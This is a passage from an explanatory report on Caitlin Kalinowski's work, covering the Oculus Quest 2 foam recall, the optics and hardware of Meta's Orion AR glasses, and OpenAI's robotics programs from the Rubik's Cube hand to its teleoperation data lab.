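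Three months later, on 27 July, it recalled about 4 million foam pieces in the United States and 172,600 in Canada. By then it had received about 5,716 reports of irritation, and about 45 people had needed medical attention, according to CPSC's *Facebook Technologies Recalls Removable Foam Facial Interfaces for Oculus Quest 2* (2021). That is roughly one report for every 700 pieces, but the rate per headset was higher because the 4 million included spares and replacements.

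Facebook offered every owner a free silicone cover to fit over the foam and stopped selling the headset worldwide until 24 August, when it could put a cover in each box. It also replaced the 64GB model with a 128GB one at the same price, $299. Andrew Bosworth, who ran the division, wrote in *Introducing a New Silicone Cover for Quest 2's Facial Interface* that the manufacturing process was safe and that the rate of irritation was in line with what experts expected from household items. Consumer Reports objected that it shouldn't take more than 5,700 complaints to prompt a recall. The criticism seems fair, because the company had been investigating since December.

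Kalinowski led VR hardware throughout, but there is no public evidence of what she decided about the foam or the timing of the recall. The foam was removable, so owners could fit the cover themselves and keep their headsets.

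## How do Meta's Orion glasses work, and what was her part in them?

Orion is a pair of prototype AR glasses that Mark Zuckerberg showed at Meta's Connect conference on 25 September 2024. Projectors in the frame send light through the lenses to the wearer's eyes, so browser windows, game pieces or a caller seem to float in the room. Kalinowski led the hardware from March 2022 until July 2024, two months before the unveiling. The project had been running for years when she arrived, and Meta had revealed its earlier name, Project Nazare, in 2021.

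The glasses work with a wristband and a pocket-sized computer that Meta calls the compute puck.

| | Orion |
| --- | --- |
| Field of view | About 70 degrees, measured diagonally |
| Weight of the glasses | 98 g |
| Battery life of the glasses | Two to three hours |
| Resolution | 13 pixels per degree |
| Number built | About 1,000 |
| Cost to build | About $10,000 a pair |

The figure for field of view, the part of the wearer's view that the display can fill, comes from Meta's own *Orion*. Road to VR's *Meta Orion Interview Dives Deep Into Details* gives a battery life of up to three hours, but The Verge's Alex Heath, in *Meta's big tease*, and Jinsong Yu, who led Orion's software, in his talk *Developing Meta's Orion AR Glasses*, both put it at about two. Two hours is probably closer to normal use. Meta planned to build about 1,000 pairs, and heise online's *Meta Orion* later reported that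 Meta had made them.

At 98 grams, Orion weighs about three times as much as ordinary sunglasses and less than a fifth as much as a Quest 3. Kalinowski told Meta in February 2023 that AR hardware had to weigh at most a sixth as much as a VR headset. A sixth of the 722-gram Quest Pro, which she discussed in the same interview, is 120 grams, so Orion met that target. It would have missed a target based on the lighter Quest 3 by 12 grams.

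### How the lens carries a picture

Orion's projectors sit at the front of the arms, beside the lenses, because a screen in front of the eye would block the view. They use microLEDs, microscopic lights that each produce their own color and brightness. Meta designed its own projector because it wanted smaller pixels than anyone else had made.

Each lens is a waveguide, a transparent plate that carries light sideways. The light takes this route:

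1. A grating, a pattern of lines far finer than a hair, bends the projector's light into the plate at a slant.
2. The light reaches the plate's surface at too great an angle to escape, so it reflects back inside. It crosses the lens in a series of these bounces.
3. Another grating bends some of the light out toward the eye. Light from the room passes through the lens, and other people can see the wearer's eyes.

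Orion's projectors produce hundreds of thousands of nits, a unit of brightness, but only 300 to 400 reach the eye. Road to VR estimated that comfortable use on a bright day would take around 3,000. Meta's *Introducing Orion, Our First True Augmented Reality Glasses* (2024) lists outdoor use among the advantages of AR glasses, but the company demonstrated Orion only indoors, according to heise online.

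The lens material determined how wide the picture could be. A material's refractive index, *n*, measures how strongly it bends light. Light stays trapped in a plate only if its angle from the perpendicular is greater than a critical angle, whose sine is 1/*n*. The best glass available to Meta's researchers in 2016 had an index of 1.8 and a critical angle of about 34 degrees. Silicon carbide has an index of 2.7 and a critical angle of about 22 degrees, so it traps light over a wider range of angles. Because each point in the picture travels through the plate at its own angle, a plate with a wider range can carry a wider picture.

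The effect is large. Suppose light can travel at up to 75 degrees from the perpendicular before its bounces land too far apart. Then the widest field of view, *F*, that one plate can carry along one direction in one color follows from

2 sin(*F*/2) = *n* sin 75° − 1.

This gives about 43 degrees for the glass and 107 for silicon carbide. The angles are smaller in real lenses because a grating bends red, green and blue light by different amounts, and one plate has to carry all three.

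Meta's researchers had to stack several glass plates to get the view they wanted. Meta's *Crystal Clear* describes stacks of three, which were heavy, thick and difficult to align. The team next tried lithium niobate, which has a refractive index of about 2.3 and would have needed two plates or possibly one. In 2019 the team and its suppliers found that pure silicon carbide is transparent. Electronics companies normally add nitrogen to the material, which turns it green.

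The researchers showed Zuckerberg both glass and silicon carbide lenses that year. The glass version produced so many rainbows that optical scientist Pasqual Rivera said "it felt like you were in a disco." The rainbows appear when outside light, such as a passing headlight, strikes the grating. Meta says silicon carbide gets rid of them. It also conducts heat, and one plate of it weighs less than two of glass. But *Meta Orion AR Glasses (Pt. 1 Waveguides)* (2024) criticized Meta for releasing few technical details and apparently not inviting the more analytical AR specialists to its demonstrations.

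The lenses were difficult to make, though. Silicon carbide is so hard that factories need diamond tools to cut and polish it. The grating's lines also have to slant, and the industry's usual method of stamping a pattern onto the plate doesn't work with such a high refractive index. Meta had to etch the lines directly into the material instead. Nobody else could make such lenses, so in 2019 two of Meta's research managers set up their own facility.

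### Why a wide view matters

The table lists weights and fields of view that UploadVR collected when Meta unveiled Orion. The last column gives the diagonal of the largest image that would fit two meters away, in inches, as for a television. For a display with field of view *F*, the diagonal at a distance *d* is 2*d* × tan(*F*/2).

| Device | Field of view | Weight on the head | Largest image at two meters |
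| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RayNeo X2 | 25° | 120 g | 35 inches |
| Snap Spectacles (2024) | 46° | 226 g | 67 inches |
| Magic Leap 2 | 70° | 260 g | 110 inches |
| Orion | 70° | 98 g | 110 inches |

Orion's image covers about 2.7 times the area of the image in Snap's glasses, if both have the same shape. Magic Leap had already reached a 70-degree field of view, but its goggles were more than twice as heavy as Orion and were connected to their computer by a cable. Orion's achievement was to fit that field of view into something close to ordinary glasses.

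The extra width also keeps objects from vanishing when the wearer moves. Yu said Orion usually leaves a margin around its content for this reason. If a window takes up 50 degrees of a 70-degree view, the wearer can turn 10 degrees either way before an edge disappears. On a 50-degree display, the same window would start to disappear with the slightest turn.

Spreading the same number of pixels over a wider view makes the picture less sharp, though. At 13 pixels per degree, Orion has roughly 910 pixels along the diagonal. Over Snap's 46 degrees, those pixels would give about 20 per degree. Fast Company Middle East found Snap's images sharper and brighter than Orion's. Orion was about as sharp as the first Oculus Rift and half as sharp as a Quest 3. Meta also showed a version with 26 pixels per degree, but its picture was dimmer.

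### Dividing the work between glasses and puck

A virtual chess set has to stay on the table when the wearer's head turns. On a headset that shows the room through cameras, software controls the picture of the table as well as the chess set. With AR glasses, the wearer sees the table directly, and Kalinowski said "you can't really do any tricks" to hide a mismatch.

Orion keeps the two aligned in three steps:

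1. Four outward-facing cameras and motion sensors on the glasses work out where the wearer's head is, using the SLAM method familiar from the Quest.
2. The glasses send that position to the puck, which runs Android. The puck draws the scene from the right angle and sends the image back.
3. The head has moved by the time the image arrives. The glasses recalculate their position 90 times a second and shift the image to match.

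When the wearer's head turns at 100 degrees per second, the view shifts by 1.1 degrees, or about 14 of Orion's pixels, between one correction and the next. Drawing a completely new image for each correction would mean sending far more data by radio, which takes a lot of power.

The radio is also the reason the glasses do so much computing themselves. Yu's team calculated that sending all the camera data to the puck would use more power than processing it in the glasses. Even after the team minimized the traffic, the wireless chip was still the hottest part of the glasses. The rest of the work is spread over 11 custom chips because a single powerful one would have created a hot spot on the wearer's face. These chips do the tracking on a few dozen milliwatts instead of several hundred.

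The glasses have no room for a fan, so their magnesium frame carries the heat away. Meta also built some demonstration pairs with transparent plastic frames, and heise online reported that these overheat after 30 minutes. The frame also has to stay rigid, because the optical parts must line up to within a tenth of a hair's width. When the frame expands or contracts with the temperature, the glasses detect the change and correct the image.

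The compute puck began as a neckband wired to the glasses. Its designers later imagined it sitting on a table during calls, with a hologram of the other person rising from it. They also tried it as a game controller. In Meta's *Orion's Compute Puck*, product director Rahul Prasad said a phone couldn't replace it because running AR glasses would drain the phone's battery and take computing power from its other tasks.

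The puck also had heat problems, and in April 2024, a few months before Kalinowski left Meta, it ran so hot that the team put cold soda cans on it during demonstrations. Yu's engineers spent several months making the software more efficient. The finished puck has to stay within about 10 or 12 feet of the glasses, and Orion's computing performance is still about a tenth of a Quest's, according to heise online.

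### How the wristband reads muscle signals

When a person pinches two fingers together, the brain sends a signal along the nerves to muscles in the forearm. The muscle fibers produce voltages as they contract, and a trace of these reaches the skin, where surface electromyography (EMG) measures it. The signal there is only microvolts (millionths of a volt), so the wristband has to amplify it.

Different muscles move different fingers, so each gesture produces its own pattern across the band's sensors. A machine learning model on the band identifies the gesture and sends the result to the glasses. Yu said the hard part was making the model small enough for the battery to last 18 hours.

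The wearer looks at a button to choose it, then pinches index finger and thumb to press it. Pinching the middle finger and thumb opens the list of apps, and flicking the thumb as if tossing a coin scrolls. The band works even when the cameras can't see the hand, so Heath could control Orion with his hand in his jacket pocket.

Meta bought CTRL Labs, a startup working on this technology, in 2019. The main research problem was that arms, skin and muscles differ from person to person. heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface* reported that Meta trained its model on data from more than 6,500 people, so that new users wouldn't have to calibrate it. In tests, people wrote a median of about 21 words per minute by tracing letters with a finger. Adapting the model to one person improved handwriting recognition by up to 16%, according to Meta's *Control Shift*.

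Those results come from Meta's broader wristband research, so they are weaker evidence about Orion's band. The review *Advances in electromyography armbands for gesture recognition and multimodal fusion* found Orion's band hard to evaluate because Meta hadn't disclosed its hardware design or performance.

### What testers found

Heath could read a web page from several feet away and noticed little or no lag when he played a version of Pong against Zuckerberg. He had to get quite close to virtual objects before their edges disappeared. Meta's AI assistant correctly labeled ingredients on a table and suggested a smoothie. But he wouldn't have wanted to watch a film on the display, and the person he video-called couldn't see him.

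Other testers were enthusiastic too. Karissa Bell, in *Meta's Orion prototype offers a glimpse into our AR future*, called Orion the most compelling case yet for AR. TechRadar's *Meta Orion hands-on* called the experience remarkably seamless. Axios' reviewer, in *Hands on with Meta's Orion glasses* (2024), found the controls intuitive but thought it felt weird to do computing tasks while looking directly at the real world, which a sharper or cheaper display wouldn't necessarily fix.

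They all tried Orion under Meta's supervision. Employees guided Heath through most of his demonstration, and computers at the side of the room could start some of the experiences. He departed from the instructions often enough to be convinced that it wasn't all staged. The testers could learn little about wearing the glasses all day from short indoor sessions, and the battery wouldn't have lasted that long anyway.

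### Why Meta didn't sell them

Meta originally meant to sell Orion. When the project left the research division in 2018, the company hoped to be shipping pairs in the low tens of thousands by 2024, Heath reported. Zuckerberg dropped the plan in 2022, when Meta was cutting costs. The hardware still has leftovers from that plan, including a GPS receiver and a cellular modem in the puck that Meta never switched on.

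The glasses cost about $10,000 a pair to make, mostly because of the lenses. "You can't imagine how horrible the yields are," Andrew Bosworth, by then Meta's chief technology officer, told Heath. A low yield means that few of the lenses made are usable, which raises the cost of each usable one. If, hypothetically, only two in ten were usable, each would cost five times as much as if all ten were. Meta had also expected other companies to adopt silicon carbide and bring its price down, but that didn't happen in time.

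According to heise online, the display accounts for about 90% of the cost, or $9,000. Road to VR reported that Meta was aiming for a consumer price of around $1,500. If everything else still cost $1,000, Meta would have to cut the display to $500, an eighteenth of its earlier cost, just to break even.

UploadVR's *Meta's Head Of AR Glasses Hardware Claims They're As Mindblowing*, citing Wayne Ma of The Information, reports that the microLED displays also had low yields. It adds that because militaries use silicon carbide in radar, US export controls would have forced Meta to assemble the glasses in the United States, although most of the parts came from China and Taiwan.

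Meta nevertheless called Orion a "product prototype" representative of something it could ship. That fairly describes how the glasses looked and worked, but Meta had no affordable way to make them. The company said it still needed to sharpen the display, shrink the frame and cut the cost. Zuckerberg also wanted a brighter picture.

### What Kalinowski did

When Kalinowski took over in March 2022, others had already made several of the most important technical choices. Researchers had been working on AR displays for years, and Meta settled on silicon carbide in July 2020. It had bought CTRL Labs for the wristband and, in 2019, secured the entire future output of a microLED startup. Her job was to turn these technologies into a wearable product.

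She told Meta that the glasses needed about six technologies that nobody had put in a product before, each at least as difficult as the new lenses in the Quest Pro. All six had to work before her team could consider shipping. If, for illustration, each had an independent 70% chance of working, the chance that all six would work was about 12%. Ming Hua, Meta's vice president for AR devices, gave a similar estimate, telling Janko Roettgers that the team had started out with odds of less than 10% (*Meta's Orion glasses show that consumer AR wearables are almost here*).

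Kalinowski had spent years working on VR headsets, which reused many phone parts, and she found Orion's uncertainty harder than her team did. Many of them had come from projects such as Microsoft's HoloLens and were used to schedules slipping. When Orion's schedule slipped, they told her it was "part of the deal." She tried to make it safe, even fun, to report mistakes early, so the team could abandon a design that wouldn't work and try another.

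She also said in that interview that Meta would ship "as soon as we possibly can." Zuckerberg had already decided not to sell Orion, so she was probably talking about a later model, or avoiding an announcement that wasn't hers to make.

In 2024, while she still had the job, she gave Nicholas Sutrich an interview for *Meta's upcoming glasses are the OMG moment that AR needs*. She compared the glasses' effect on her to that of the original Rift and said nothing had prepared her for the wide field of view. She also said her team had changed its plans to use recent progress in AI. For example, AI could clean up noisy images, which allowed smaller camera sensors and left more room for batteries and processors.

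Kalinowski led Orion's hardware work, and the hardware came together while she was in charge. Mobile World Live wrote that she led the development of Orion, but that is too broad, since hundreds of engineers worked on the project. Yu led the software and Prasad the product planning, while Meta's optical researchers invented the lenses. Public accounts don't connect Kalinowski with any particular design decision, so it is hard to tell how different Orion would have been under somebody else.

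### What became of the technology

The wristband reached customers first. In September 2025 Meta introduced the Meta Ray-Ban Display, a $799 pair of glasses that comes with a version of the wristband called the Neural Band. Reviewer Norm Chan discussed the product in Voices of VR's *Kick-off of Meta Connect Coverage*. The glasses have a small display in the right lens only, with a field of view of about 20 degrees, which is enough for messages and directions. That is the width of a 28-inch screen seen from two meters away, compared with a 110-inch screen for Orion. Some of the software that Orion used to understand its surroundings also runs on the Quest 3S headset.

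Meta planned a cheaper successor to Orion, code-named Artemis. Executives told Heath that its lenses wouldn't use silicon carbide and that its frame would be about half as thick. They expected a sharper picture but a narrower view. Ma had earlier reported a field of view of about 50 degrees and a release around 2027. A 50-degree view would still allow a 73-inch image at two meters, but with less spare width to keep objects from disappearing at the edges.

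Silicon carbide may become affordable. Manufacturers expanded production for an electric-car boom that was smaller than they expected, and the surplus has started to lower prices. They are also moving to larger wafers, the round slices from which Meta cuts its lenses. A 12-inch wafer has nine times the area of a 4-inch one, so it would yield many more glasses, though not "exponentially more", as Meta research director Barry Silverstein said.

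By then Meta may not need silicon carbide. In January 2026 Lumus, which developed the waveguide in the Ray-Ban Display, announced a waveguide with a 70-degree field of view that doesn't depend on the material, according to Road to VR's *Meta Waveguide Provider Claims “world's first” 70° FoV Waveguide* (2026). If Lumus can manufacture it cheaply and with a good picture, Orion's most expensive component will have lost its main advantage, a wide field of view.

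Orion remained a development device, and Meta had never sold it as of September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Orion*). That month, Meta announced a different product, VR Glasses, which it plans to release in 2027 for $1,299. They weigh about 100 grams because the processor, battery and storage are in a puck that clips to a pocket (Horaczek, 2026, *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*). Orion divides the work in much the same way, but it is for AR, not VR. The VR Glasses also have to be connected to their puck by a cable (Pero, 2026, *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On*), whereas Orion's engineers had gone to great trouble to get rid of the cable.

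## What was OpenAI's robotics program up to March 2026?

OpenAI had two robotics programs before Kalinowski resigned. The first trained a robot hand in simulation and ended in October 2020. In the second, which began in 2024, OpenAI first developed AI for other companies' robots, then started building hardware and paying people to teach robot arms household tasks. OpenAI lacked data on how robots should move both times, and the programs differed mainly in how it tried to get that data.

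### The hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube

In May 2017 OpenAI set out to train a humanlike robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Its researchers did this in simulation within about two months, but a year later the real hand could still only rotate a plain block. By October 2019 it could sometimes solve the cube.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The AI had to learn the finger movements for two moves: a quarter turn of the top face, and a flip that brought another face to the top.

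The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they work. The program earned 5 points for each completed turn or flip and a little for getting closer to the goal, and it lost 20 points for dropping the cube. Training took far more attempts than a physical hand could withstand, so the team did all of it in simulation.

No simulation matches a real hand exactly, because friction, stretchy tendons and a slightly loose cube are hard to model. A program can therefore master the simulated hand and fail with the real one. The researchers' answer was to vary the simulation so widely that reality would be just one more variation. In earlier work they had chosen the ranges by hand. For the cube they automated the choice, a method they called automatic domain randomization:

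1. Training starts in a single simulated world, with values measured on the real robot.
2. The software picks one property, such as the size of the cube, and sets it to the edge of its current range. It draws the other properties at random from their own ranges.
3. After enough attempts, it averages the hand's results. If they beat an upper threshold, it widens the range by a fixed step. If they fall below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.
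4. It keeps doing this for both ends of every range, so the training gets harder as the hand improves.

The team measured variety by averaging log(*Hᵢ* − *Lᵢ*) over all *d* properties, where *Lᵢ* and *Hᵢ* are the lowest and highest values of property *i*. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (on Earth it is 9.8), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

A single fixed way of moving is unlikely to work in all those worlds, so the researchers gave the program a memory that let it adjust to the one it was in. In simulated tests, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the flips slowed and then sped up again, which is good evidence that the program was working out the physics as it went.

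The training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The simulated hands accumulated about 13,000 years of practice.

### How often the hand succeeded

Akkaya and colleagues tested each version of the program ten times on the real hand. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence took 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns.

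| How the team varied the simulation | What sensed the turned faces | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatically, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatically, months (best version) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
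| Same best version | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 60% and 20% success rates in OpenAI's announcement are the best version's results. That version used cameras to track the cube's position, but electronics inside the cube reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand never finished the full sequence. The rates also come from only ten trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20% rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

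A small chance of error at each step can also make a long task likely to fail. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a 20% chance of completing all 43 steps would mean the hand got each one right about 96% of the time.

The best evidence for automatic variation comes from the simpler block task, where the team trained one program with hand-chosen ranges and another with automatic ones, for the same time and with the same computing power. In simulation they did about equally well, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 successes out of 50, respectively. On the real hand, the program trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes, compared with 2.7 for the other.

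The hand could also handle conditions that weren't part of its training. It kept turning the cube's faces when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were strapped together, and when a researcher poked it with a toy giraffe, though the team didn't measure how much worse it did. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* that even the earlier block result had "kind of amazed" her.

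### Why OpenAI closed the team

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI cofounder who ran robotics, said in a 2021 podcast that he had disbanded the team. Accounts differ on when this happened. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) gives 2021 in its headline but 2020 in the text. *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group* (Oitzman, 2024) describes a three-year break, which also implies 2021.

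The right date is October 2020. In July 2021 an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision "last October." The later date probably comes from the podcast. The robotics team also released another paper in January 2021, three months after the decision, which may have added to the confusion. This was *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, by Noh, Weng and colleagues.

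Zaremba's main reason was the shortage of data. Language models such as GPT-3 become able to do many tasks by first learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Robots had no comparable store of examples. His team had hoped to get very far with data the robots generated themselves, but he had come to think that pre-training added "IQ points" a hundred times more efficiently, which was a figure of speech rather than a measurement. The spokesperson added that reinforcement learning was progressing faster when people rated a model's output.

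Zaremba said in Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?* that he still believed in the team's approach to the hand and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. But OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and other projects seemed more likely to achieve it. VentureBeat suspected that money was also a factor, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI had taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't give it as a reason.

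In the same interview, Zaremba said robotics might take off if somebody found a natural way to collect a lot of data, or if video models became as powerful as text models already were. He expected the second to be difficult, because video takes far more computing power than text and a very large model might be too slow to control a robot in real time. OpenAI later pursued both ideas.

### From supplying robot makers to building robots

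OpenAI returned to robotics first as an investor. In March 2023, its startup fund led a $23.5 million round in 1X, the company behind the NEO home robot. According to a Forbes report quoted by OODA Loop, the fund also invested in Figure, a California company developing humanoid robots. OpenAI also invested in Physical Intelligence, a startup that develops AI models for many kinds of robots.

OpenAI went further with Figure. When Figure raised $675 million in early 2024, OpenAI agreed to build specialized AI models for the company's humanoids, Fortune (2024) reported. Peter Welinder, then vice president of product and partnerships, spoke for OpenAI. He had worked on the Rubik's Cube hand and later headed the Consumer Hardware Division.

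A demonstration that March gave an idea of how the two companies divided the work. A Figure robot described what was in front of it and handed a man an apple when he asked for something to eat. OpenAI's model interpreted the scene and handled the conversation, much as its models already did in ChatGPT, while Figure's own neural networks moved the robot's hands.

OpenAI started hiring for a new robotics team at about the same time. Forbes broke the news at the end of May 2024, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024). Several members of the old team still worked there. The new team was about two months old and was meant to work with robot makers rather than compete with them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly rebuilding its robotics division*. OpenAI advertised for research engineers to "unlock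 new capabilities for our partners' robots," in a job posting that Wodecki quoted.

By January 2025, two months after Kalinowski joined, the job advertisements had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* lists openings for a sensor engineer, a technical project manager, and a mechanical engineer to work on parts such as gearboxes and motors. The mechanical engineering role suggests that OpenAI planned to develop robot hardware, not only supply models.

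Figure ended the partnership in February 2025, saying it would develop its own robot AI, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI had already hired Kalinowski and advertised the engineering jobs by then, so its turn to hardware came before the split. It isn't known whether that change helped to end the partnership.

### The San Francisco lab

OpenAI opened a robotics lab in San Francisco that same month. Nearly all public information about the lab's first year comes from a January 2026 Business Insider report, which relied on unnamed insiders, and from other outlets' summaries of it.

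TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that the lab shared a building with OpenAI's finance team, and that about 100 people collected data there, training robot arms to do basic household tasks. Gizmochina reports that the lab ran 24 hours a day and had at least a dozen robotics engineers. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI builds secret robotics lab to train household agents* (2026) reports that the data collectors were contractors, the arms were Franka models, and OpenAI planned a second site in Richmond, California.

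These accounts share one origin, so their agreement adds little evidence. OpenAI's job advertisements are better confirmation of the general picture, though they appeared after Kalinowski left. The advertisement for an *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*, online by June 2026, refers to robotic stations and "a large managed workforce." The one for an *Operations Program Manager* mentions data collection facilities, in the plural. Another, for a field engineer, says that OpenAI robotics "depends on high-quality real-world robot data." None of them gives the number of workers or robots.

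The lab was a version of Zaremba's first idea, although its way of collecting data was not especially natural. OpenAI had once given up on robots because it lacked training examples, and it was now hiring people to produce those examples.

### How a person teaches a robot arm

The lab used teleoperation, or remote control, with a cheap controller called GELLO. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its own system, but the usual process is as follows:

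1. **Moving the controller.** The operator holds a small copy of the robot arm and bends it through the task, for example picking up a cup. A sensor in each joint measures its angle.
2. **Copying the movement.** Software sends those angles to the real arm, whose joints turn to match. The operator watches and corrects the movement along the way.
3. **Recording.** Many times a second, the computer saves the camera images, the arm's joint positions and the operator's command. Afterward somebody discards the bad attempts.
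4. **Training.** A model receives the recorded images and joint positions and predicts the command. The training software adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what the operator did.
5. **Testing.** The model controls the arm without a person. Its failures show the team which demonstrations to collect next.

The simplest form of step 4 is behavioral cloning. If *o* is what the robot senses, *a* is the operator's command, and *π*(*o*) is the model's prediction, training adjusts the model to minimize the average of (*a* − *π*(*o*))². The method needs no reward or simulator. According to *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025), researchers have used even this simple technique to get mobile robots to do tasks in offices.

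Its weakness is that errors build up. If a model makes ten decisions a second, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in a one-minute task is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. A mistake also puts the arm in a position the operator may never have put it in, so the model may have no example of what to do next. For this reason, teams often record people recovering from mistakes.

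A vision-language-action model learns from the same kind of recordings but also takes a written instruction, so a single model can learn many tasks. Plain behavioral cloning often produces a separate model for each task.

### The GELLO controller

For a lab with many operators, GELLO's most important design choices are that it is cheap, has the same joints as the robot, and sends joint angles directly. *GELLO* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2023) describes versions built for three common arms, including the Franka. Each is a half-size, 3D-printed copy of the arm with small motors at the joints. The motors' sensors measure angles to within 0.088 degrees, and the motors' resistance steadies the operator's hand. Rubber bands or springs stop the elbow from sagging.

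Other cheap controllers specify only where the robot's hand should go, and software works out the joint angles. Some positions are out of reach, and near others the arm can lock up or swing its elbow into something, which the operator may not expect. With GELLO, the operator can feel the small arm reach its limits before the large one does.

Engineers had long used a second full-size robot as the controller, which gives the same advantage but costs much more. Wu and colleagues estimated that a GELLO costs $300 and a second UR5, a common industrial arm, costs $30,000. At those prices, a lab with 33 single-arm stations would spend about $10,000 on controllers instead of about $1 million.

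Twelve volunteers with no professional training in teleoperation tested GELLO. Each controlled two UR5 arms in five tasks with GELLO, with Meta Quest 2 hand controllers, and with 3D mice, which are knobs that the user pushes and twists. They had five minutes to practice with each device, in random order.

| Task | GELLO | Quest 2 controllers | 3D mice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a hat on a rack | 92% | 92% | 75% |
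| Take a sleeping mask out of a case | 92% | 83% | 58% |
| Pass a banana from arm to arm | 100% | 75% | 67% |
| Fold a towel | 92% | 58% | 58% |
| Plug in a USB cable | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Average | 92% | 72% | 63% |

People did as well with the Quest controllers as with GELLO on the hat task, which needed only one arm, but they did worse with the Quest controllers when they had to coordinate two. In 60 attempts with the Quest controllers, the arms hit each other or themselves five times and the surroundings six times. With GELLO, the figures were one and three.

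GELLO's inventors ran this test themselves. It had 12 volunteers, so one extra failure changes a task's score by eight percentage points. The volunteers were beginners, and somebody who operates an arm all day might overcome much of the awkwardness of a VR controller, so the study probably overstates GELLO's advantage for a lab like OpenAI's. It also didn't test whether models learn better from GELLO recordings.

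GELLO also gives no force feedback, because its motors are too weak. An operator pushing in a plug has to judge by eye how hard the arm is pressing. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* describes a later attempt to add that feedback to a GELLO used with a Franka arm, the combination the San Francisco lab reportedly used.

### How many hours could the lab record?

OpenAI hasn't said how much data the lab produced, but the reported staffing allows a rough estimate. Suppose that the 100 collectors are the total across all shifts, and that each works eight hours a day for 240 days a year. People on a shift also rearrange objects, wait for repairs and take breaks, so assume that they spend half of it recording. If 80% of the recordings are usable, the lab gets

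100 × 8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 320 hours a day,

or 76,800 hours a year. The two middle assumptions are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the shift spent recording | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of recordings that are usable | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Usable hours a day | 120 | 320 | 504 |
| Usable hours a year | 28,800 | 76,800 | About 121,000 |

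These figures are for a lab at its January 2026 size. TMTPost reported that the operation had more than quadrupled in its first year. If the workforce grew steadily from 25 to 100, the middle estimate for that year drops to 48,000 hours.

That would still be a lot for robotics. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Private collections may be larger. A fully staffed lab would match ABC-130K in 11 working days on the middle assumptions and in about six weeks on the cautious ones.

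A year of recording, at 76,800 hours, is just under nine years of continuous experience, while the Rubik's Cube hand from OpenAI's first robotics program trained on 13,000 simulated years. An hour of demonstration is worth much more than an hour of trial and error, because the person already knows how to do the task. But the lab has to pay that person. At an assumed $30 per hour worked, it would spend about $5.8 million a year on collectors, or $75 per usable hour, before paying for robots, engineers or space.

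The number of hours matters, but Wu and colleagues also stressed the quality and variety of demonstrations. A hundred hours of folding the same towel on the same table teach a model little about folding other items in other places. There is no public information on how varied the lab's tasks were.

### Humanoids, and the lab's place in the company

Gizmochina reported that the site focused mainly on robot arms and that humanoids were not yet a priority. Starting with arms makes sense because a team can study how to handle objects without also having to keep a robot upright. TMTPost's headline calls the site a humanoid robotics lab, which fits the program's ambition more than the work reported there.

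OpenAI had shown earlier signs of interest in humanoids. In September 2025, WIRED reported that the company was hiring researchers with humanoid experience. The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*, names Chengshu Li, who came from Stanford, where he had worked on ways to measure the performance of humanoid household robots. Job advertisements listed experience with teleoperation and simulation, so the company hadn't abandoned its older method altogether. Urwin (2025), in *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era*, also pointed to trademark filings. Companies file trademarks for many products they never make, so Li's arrival is stronger evidence, though a researcher who has tested humanoids can also work on robot arms.

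One person familiar with OpenAI's strategy said that its hardware projects, including robotics, were all at an early stage and that none was part of the company's "core mission." A hundred data collectors was a large commitment for a robotics team but a small one for OpenAI. The accounts contain much more about how fast the lab grew than about what its robotic arms had learned to do, and OpenAI had published no success rates like those for the Rubik's Cube hand.

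OpenAI's plan went beyond collecting demonstrations. The company later told Shao that at the start of 2026 its researchers had expected to make progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, its video generator. To produce a convincing video of a falling cup, a model has to capture something about how objects move, and the researchers hoped this would help with controlling a robot. This was Zaremba's second idea, and OpenAI was still pursuing it a few weeks before Kalinowski resigned.

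## What did she run at OpenAI?

According to OpenAI, Kalinowski was running its robot hardware and the robotics team's operations when she resigned. She had described a bigger job when she joined sixteen months earlier. Each description may have been accurate when it was given, because OpenAI ended up with a separate division for consumer devices. But she probably never ran the whole robotics program.

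### The two descriptions

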